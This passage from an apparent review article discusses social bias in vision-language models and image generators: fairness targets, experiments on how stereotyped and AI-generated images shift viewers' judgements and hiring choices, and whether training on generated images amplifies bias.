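Many corrections aim for equal shares of each group, and Smith and colleagues complain that researchers rarely defend this choice. Equal shares ignore real differences in who does what. In *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection to demographic parity, the rule that a system must give a positive result equally often for every group. In hiring or lending, this rule can force a system to accept unqualified people from one group over qualified people from another.

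The objection is strong for systems that describe real pictures. Suppose 30 of 100 photographed men and 10 of 100 photographed women are snowboarding. A captioner that mentioned snowboarding equally often for both would have to be wrong about at least 20 people. A better target is a captioner that recognises snowboarding as accurately for women as for men.

The objection to equal shares is weaker for image generators. Depicting an engineer doesn't deprive a real person of a job, and no particular engineer is the correct answer to "a photo of an engineer". Matching the workforce is also a value judgement, since it preserves existing inequalities and requires choosing a country. Equal shares are a defensible target for an open prompt if the developer justifies them and states how much deviation is acceptable.

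Even a good target can produce a misleading score. Opposite stereotypes in different professions can cancel out in the total, so Jung and colleagues score each profession separately. But a generator could still score well by drawing equal numbers of male and female doctors while showing the men operating and the women holding a patient's hand.

Lee and colleagues describe a dispute over whether to remove bias from a model's embeddings. Some researchers object that this bias doesn't always reach the output and that removing it often makes models less accurate. Others reply that nobody can guarantee it won't affect the output in some later use. Developers can address both concerns by checking the finished captions, answers and pictures after any internal correction, including details that the correction did not target.

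## What do stereotyped images do to viewers and to later models?

A stereotyped picture can influence the people who see it, and later models if developers collect it as training data. The case for calling such pictures a representational harm depends on their effect on viewers, because that kind of harm works by changing what people believe about a group. Experiments have found that pictures shift people's judgements, at least briefly. The evidence on later models is more mixed.

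### Are online images more gendered than online text?

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared how strongly images and texts link 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse", "banker" and "neighbour", with women or men. For each category, they downloaded the top 100 results from Google Images in August 2020 and had three people judge the gender of each face. A category scored −1 if all its faces were female, 0 if half were and 1 if all were male. For text, they used word embeddings trained on more than 100 billion words from Google News and measured whether each category's name lay closer to words like "woman" and "her" or to words like "man" and "his".

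The two scores correlated at 0.5 across the 2,986 categories that had both, but the images were more strongly gendered than the text, for both female and male categories. The images also leaned further towards men overall, with an average score of 0.14 (about 57% men) against 0.03 for text. For 685 occupations matched with US labour statistics, the average was 0.15 in images, 0.08 in the workforce and 0 in text. The images overstated men's share of these jobs by about 3.5 percentage points, while the text understated it.

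The size of the gap between images and text is less certain, because gender was measured as a share of faces in images and as a distance between words in text. On the original text scale, the most female category was "chairwoman" at −0.42 and the most male was "guy" at 0.33. The researchers stretched the scale until these two reached −1 and 1, so every other category's score depends partly on those two words. They report that other ways of adjusting the scale gave the same result.

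People made these pictures, mostly for blogs, businesses, news sites and stock-photo collections, although Google's ranking determined their order. The study is therefore evidence about the material models learn from, not how models use it. It suggests one reason a model trained on web images might pick up stronger gender associations than one trained on web text, even if neither exaggerates the associations in its data.

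### Searching for pictures or for words

Guilbeault and colleagues then ran an experiment with 423 US adults. Participants in two groups each looked up 22 occupations from a list of 54. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture for each occupation, and the other searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated the gender they associated with an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

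The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group, and the text and control groups hardly differed. If the ratings were proportions, this would be a move from a 60–40 split to 63–37. Some occupations shifted much more. For example, the text group rated "model" at −0.32 and the image group at −0.62. But the researchers measured the strength of the associations, not their accuracy, so some of these shifts may have brought people closer to the truth.

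Much of the effect probably arises because a sentence about a doctor can leave gender out, while a photograph seldom does. The uploaded pictures were far more gendered than the uploaded descriptions, by 0.42 on the same scale. To test whether pictures also have a stronger effect when both pictures and text reveal gender, Guilbeault and colleagues compared only the participants whose uploads revealed it. The average strength was 0.41 after pictures and 0.35 after text. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose their own uploads, and someone who already thinks of nurses as women may be more likely to choose a picture or description of a female nurse.

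The only evidence that the effect lasted comes from an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people are at pairing men with science and women with the liberal arts than the reverse. Right after the task, the image group's bias was 0.11 higher than the control group's on the test's scale. The difference between the image and text groups was 0.05, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). Three days later, the image group still scored higher than the control group. This suggests that looking at pictures of occupations had a lasting effect, but not that pictures had a more lasting effect than text. Psychologists dispute the test's reliability, and the researchers call these results suggestive.

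### Pictures made by Stable Diffusion

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a similar experiment with generated pictures. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1 make 100 headshots of "a financial manager", and 85% of them showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers.

The experiment had 100 participants and three stages:

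1. In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman who were White, Asian or Black) and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager.
2. Half of the participants then saw 100 sets of three Stable Diffusion headshots, for 1.5 seconds each, and knew that an AI had made them. The other half saw abstract patterns called fractals.
3. Everyone repeated the first task.

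| Group | Picked the White man before | Picked the White man after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Stable Diffusion's managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% |

Random choice would select the White man 16.7% of the time, so both groups began with a strong preference for him. The generated pictures raised that preference by about 7 points relative to the fractals, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13 points. Glickman and Sharot found the same result in a follow-up with a slightly different task. They did not test how long the effect lasts.

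The comparison with fractals rules out the possibility that people choose White men more often simply because they repeat the task. It doesn't show whether the generator's exaggeration contributed to this change, because photographs of real financial managers might have shifted people's choices too. A control group that saw headshots in the same proportions as the real workforce would have isolated the effect of the extra White men. Participants may also have treated the pictures as information, since people who have just seen 300 headshots of financial managers, nearly all of them White men, have some reason to change their answer about who is likely to be one.

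If pictures can strengthen a stereotype, different pictures might weaken it. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) tested this in four preregistered survey experiments, using a version of Stable Diffusion XL adjusted to produce a mix of people. In the experiment on race, for example, the adjusted model's six pictures each showed a person of a different race. In all four experiments, participants who saw the more varied pictures showed less bias than participants who saw no generated pictures. This is some support for correcting generators, but participants answered the survey soon after seeing the pictures, so their answers may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

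### From beliefs to hiring

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) describes a later experiment on age as well as gender. Women appear younger than men in online pictures, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In the experiment, 459 US adults searched for pictures of occupations or, in the control group, of unrelated things, then estimated the average age of people in an occupation. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an age 1.75 years lower than the control group did, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man estimated one 0.64 years higher.

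The paper also reports a direct difference of 5.46 years between uploads of women and of men. This is hard to reconcile with the other two figures, which add up to only 2.4 years. As in the earlier experiment, participants chose the pictures themselves, so a person who thought of workers in an occupation as young may have been more likely to choose a young woman.

According to the abstract, searching for images also amplified bias in hiring preferences. The main evidence is a correlation. Participants who had not searched for pictures of occupations recommended hiring younger people for occupations associated with women and older people for those associated with men. This shows that people connect gender with the ideal age for a job, but not that pictures caused the connection. The experiment also had no text group, so it can't test the earlier finding that pictures influence people more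 than words.

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, studied something closer to a hiring decision. They first found that human raters judged faces from 23 image generators more attractive than photographs of real people. They then had 570 US adults assess applicants for a customer-service job in a simulation. Twelve of the applicants were real people, whose photographs and written qualifications were the same for every participant. Eight other profiles, mixed in with these, had ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness.

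| Faces on the other eight profiles | Real candidates advanced to an interview |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% |
| Attractive AI-generated faces | 72.5% |

Participants who saw the AI-generated faces also rated the real candidates as less trustworthy and less suitable for the job. The mechanism probably differs from the one in the other experiments. Participants may have judged real people against unusually attractive faces, rather than learned who usually does a job. But the generated faces also differed from the ordinary ones in polish and demographic mix, so attractiveness may not be the whole explanation. The retouching was too slight to show whether it is.

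The experiment is evidence that generated pictures can harm applicants who don't appear in them. It isn't evidence of stereotyping, because the result is an average over all the real candidates, and evidence of stereotyping would require a comparison in which some groups, such as women or Black applicants, lost more than others. None of these experiments followed real employers or measured who got a job.

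### Do people and models reinforce each other?

Glickman and Sharot argue that human and machine biases can reinforce each other. They tested this with a simpler task that involved no stereotypes. Fifty people glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

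The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, with just enough of them switched to make 53% "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it classified every face as "sad". If the faces give no clue to the answer, "sad" is always the slightly better guess. A captioning model that writes "man" for every bundled-up snowboarder exaggerates for the same reason.

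New participants then did the task while seeing the network's answers. They judged each set before seeing the network's answer to it, but their rate of "sad" judgements still rose from 49.9% to 56.3%. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. When the researchers passed the network off as a person, the rate rose by 3.9 points instead of 6.4. Labelling a picture as AI-generated may therefore not protect viewers, although people may trust a computer more to average faces than to depict a profession.

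Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they did not train a second network on the judgements of people influenced by the first. They therefore can't say whether the bias would have kept growing.

### Training on generated images

Stereotypes return to models more directly through the images themselves, because developers who collect images from the web now also collect generated ones. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) simulated this by replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the images in two datasets with images that Stable Diffusion generated from the original captions. They then trained CLIP-style models on one dataset, which has 2.8 million image-text pairs, and two captioners, ClipCap and a transformer, on the other, COCO.

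The CLIP-style models showed no general rise in bias, and about half of the comparisons had no clear trend. As the share of generated images grew, the gap between age groups widened in how well a model found the right picture for a caption. On the same dataset, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. When bias was measured by how tightly a model clustered the pictures of each group, the age gap narrowed.

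For the captioners, the table gives the leakage score LIC, which measures how much more a model's captions reveal about a person's group than human captions do.

| Images replaced | ClipCap, gender | ClipCap, skin tone | Transformer, gender | Transformer, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
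| 80% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| All | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Chen and colleagues single out the rise in ClipCap's skin-tone score, from 1.1 to 3.1, as amplification. The rise may be partly due to chance, since skin-tone scores varied about as much between training runs in the 2022 study that introduced LIC. More than half of the rise also came in the last step, when no real images were left and the captions became much worse. ClipCap's score for shared wording with human captions fell from 102.4 to 84.6.

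Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why bias didn't rise more. The original datasets were already heavily skewed, so replacing their images with skewed ones changed little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also tended to blur faces in groups, which may have kept the models from learning about gender and age. Newer generators produce clearer faces, so this benefit may disappear.

The choice of prompts is probably another reason. Chen and colleagues used full captions, and because many captions state a person's gender, the generator had few chances to fill in a stereotype. Seshadri and colleagues found far less amplification when they prompted Stable Diffusion with full training captions than with short prompts. People who post generated pictures may often write shorter prompts than Chen and colleagues used, so their experiment could understate the risk.

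The study also covered only one round of training, and the new models were not generators. Chen and colleagues cite Taori and others, who found that biases in a dataset can grow when developers use generated data in successive rounds of training.

A simple calculation shows why the number of rounds of training matters. Suppose men are 60% of the engineers in a set of real images, and a generator squares the ratio of men to women, as guidance with w = 1 does when half the people in its unprompted images are men. The first generator turns a ratio of 1.5 to 1 into 2.25 to 1, so 69% of its engineers are men. Developers then train each new generator either on the previous one's images alone or on an equal mix of those and real images.

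| Generator | Men, trained on generated images only | Men, trained on half real images |
|---|---|---|
| First (real images only) | 69% | 69% |
| Second | 84% | 77% |
| Third | 96% | 82% |
| After many rounds | nearly 100% | 90% |

One round adds 9 points to the share of men, which may be too small a change to detect in a noisy experiment, but after a few more rounds almost no women remain in the images. Including real images in the training data limits this drift but doesn't stop it. If the generator reproduced its data exactly, the share of men would stay at 60% after any number of rounds, so the long-run risk depends on whether generators exaggerate at all under the prompts people actually use.
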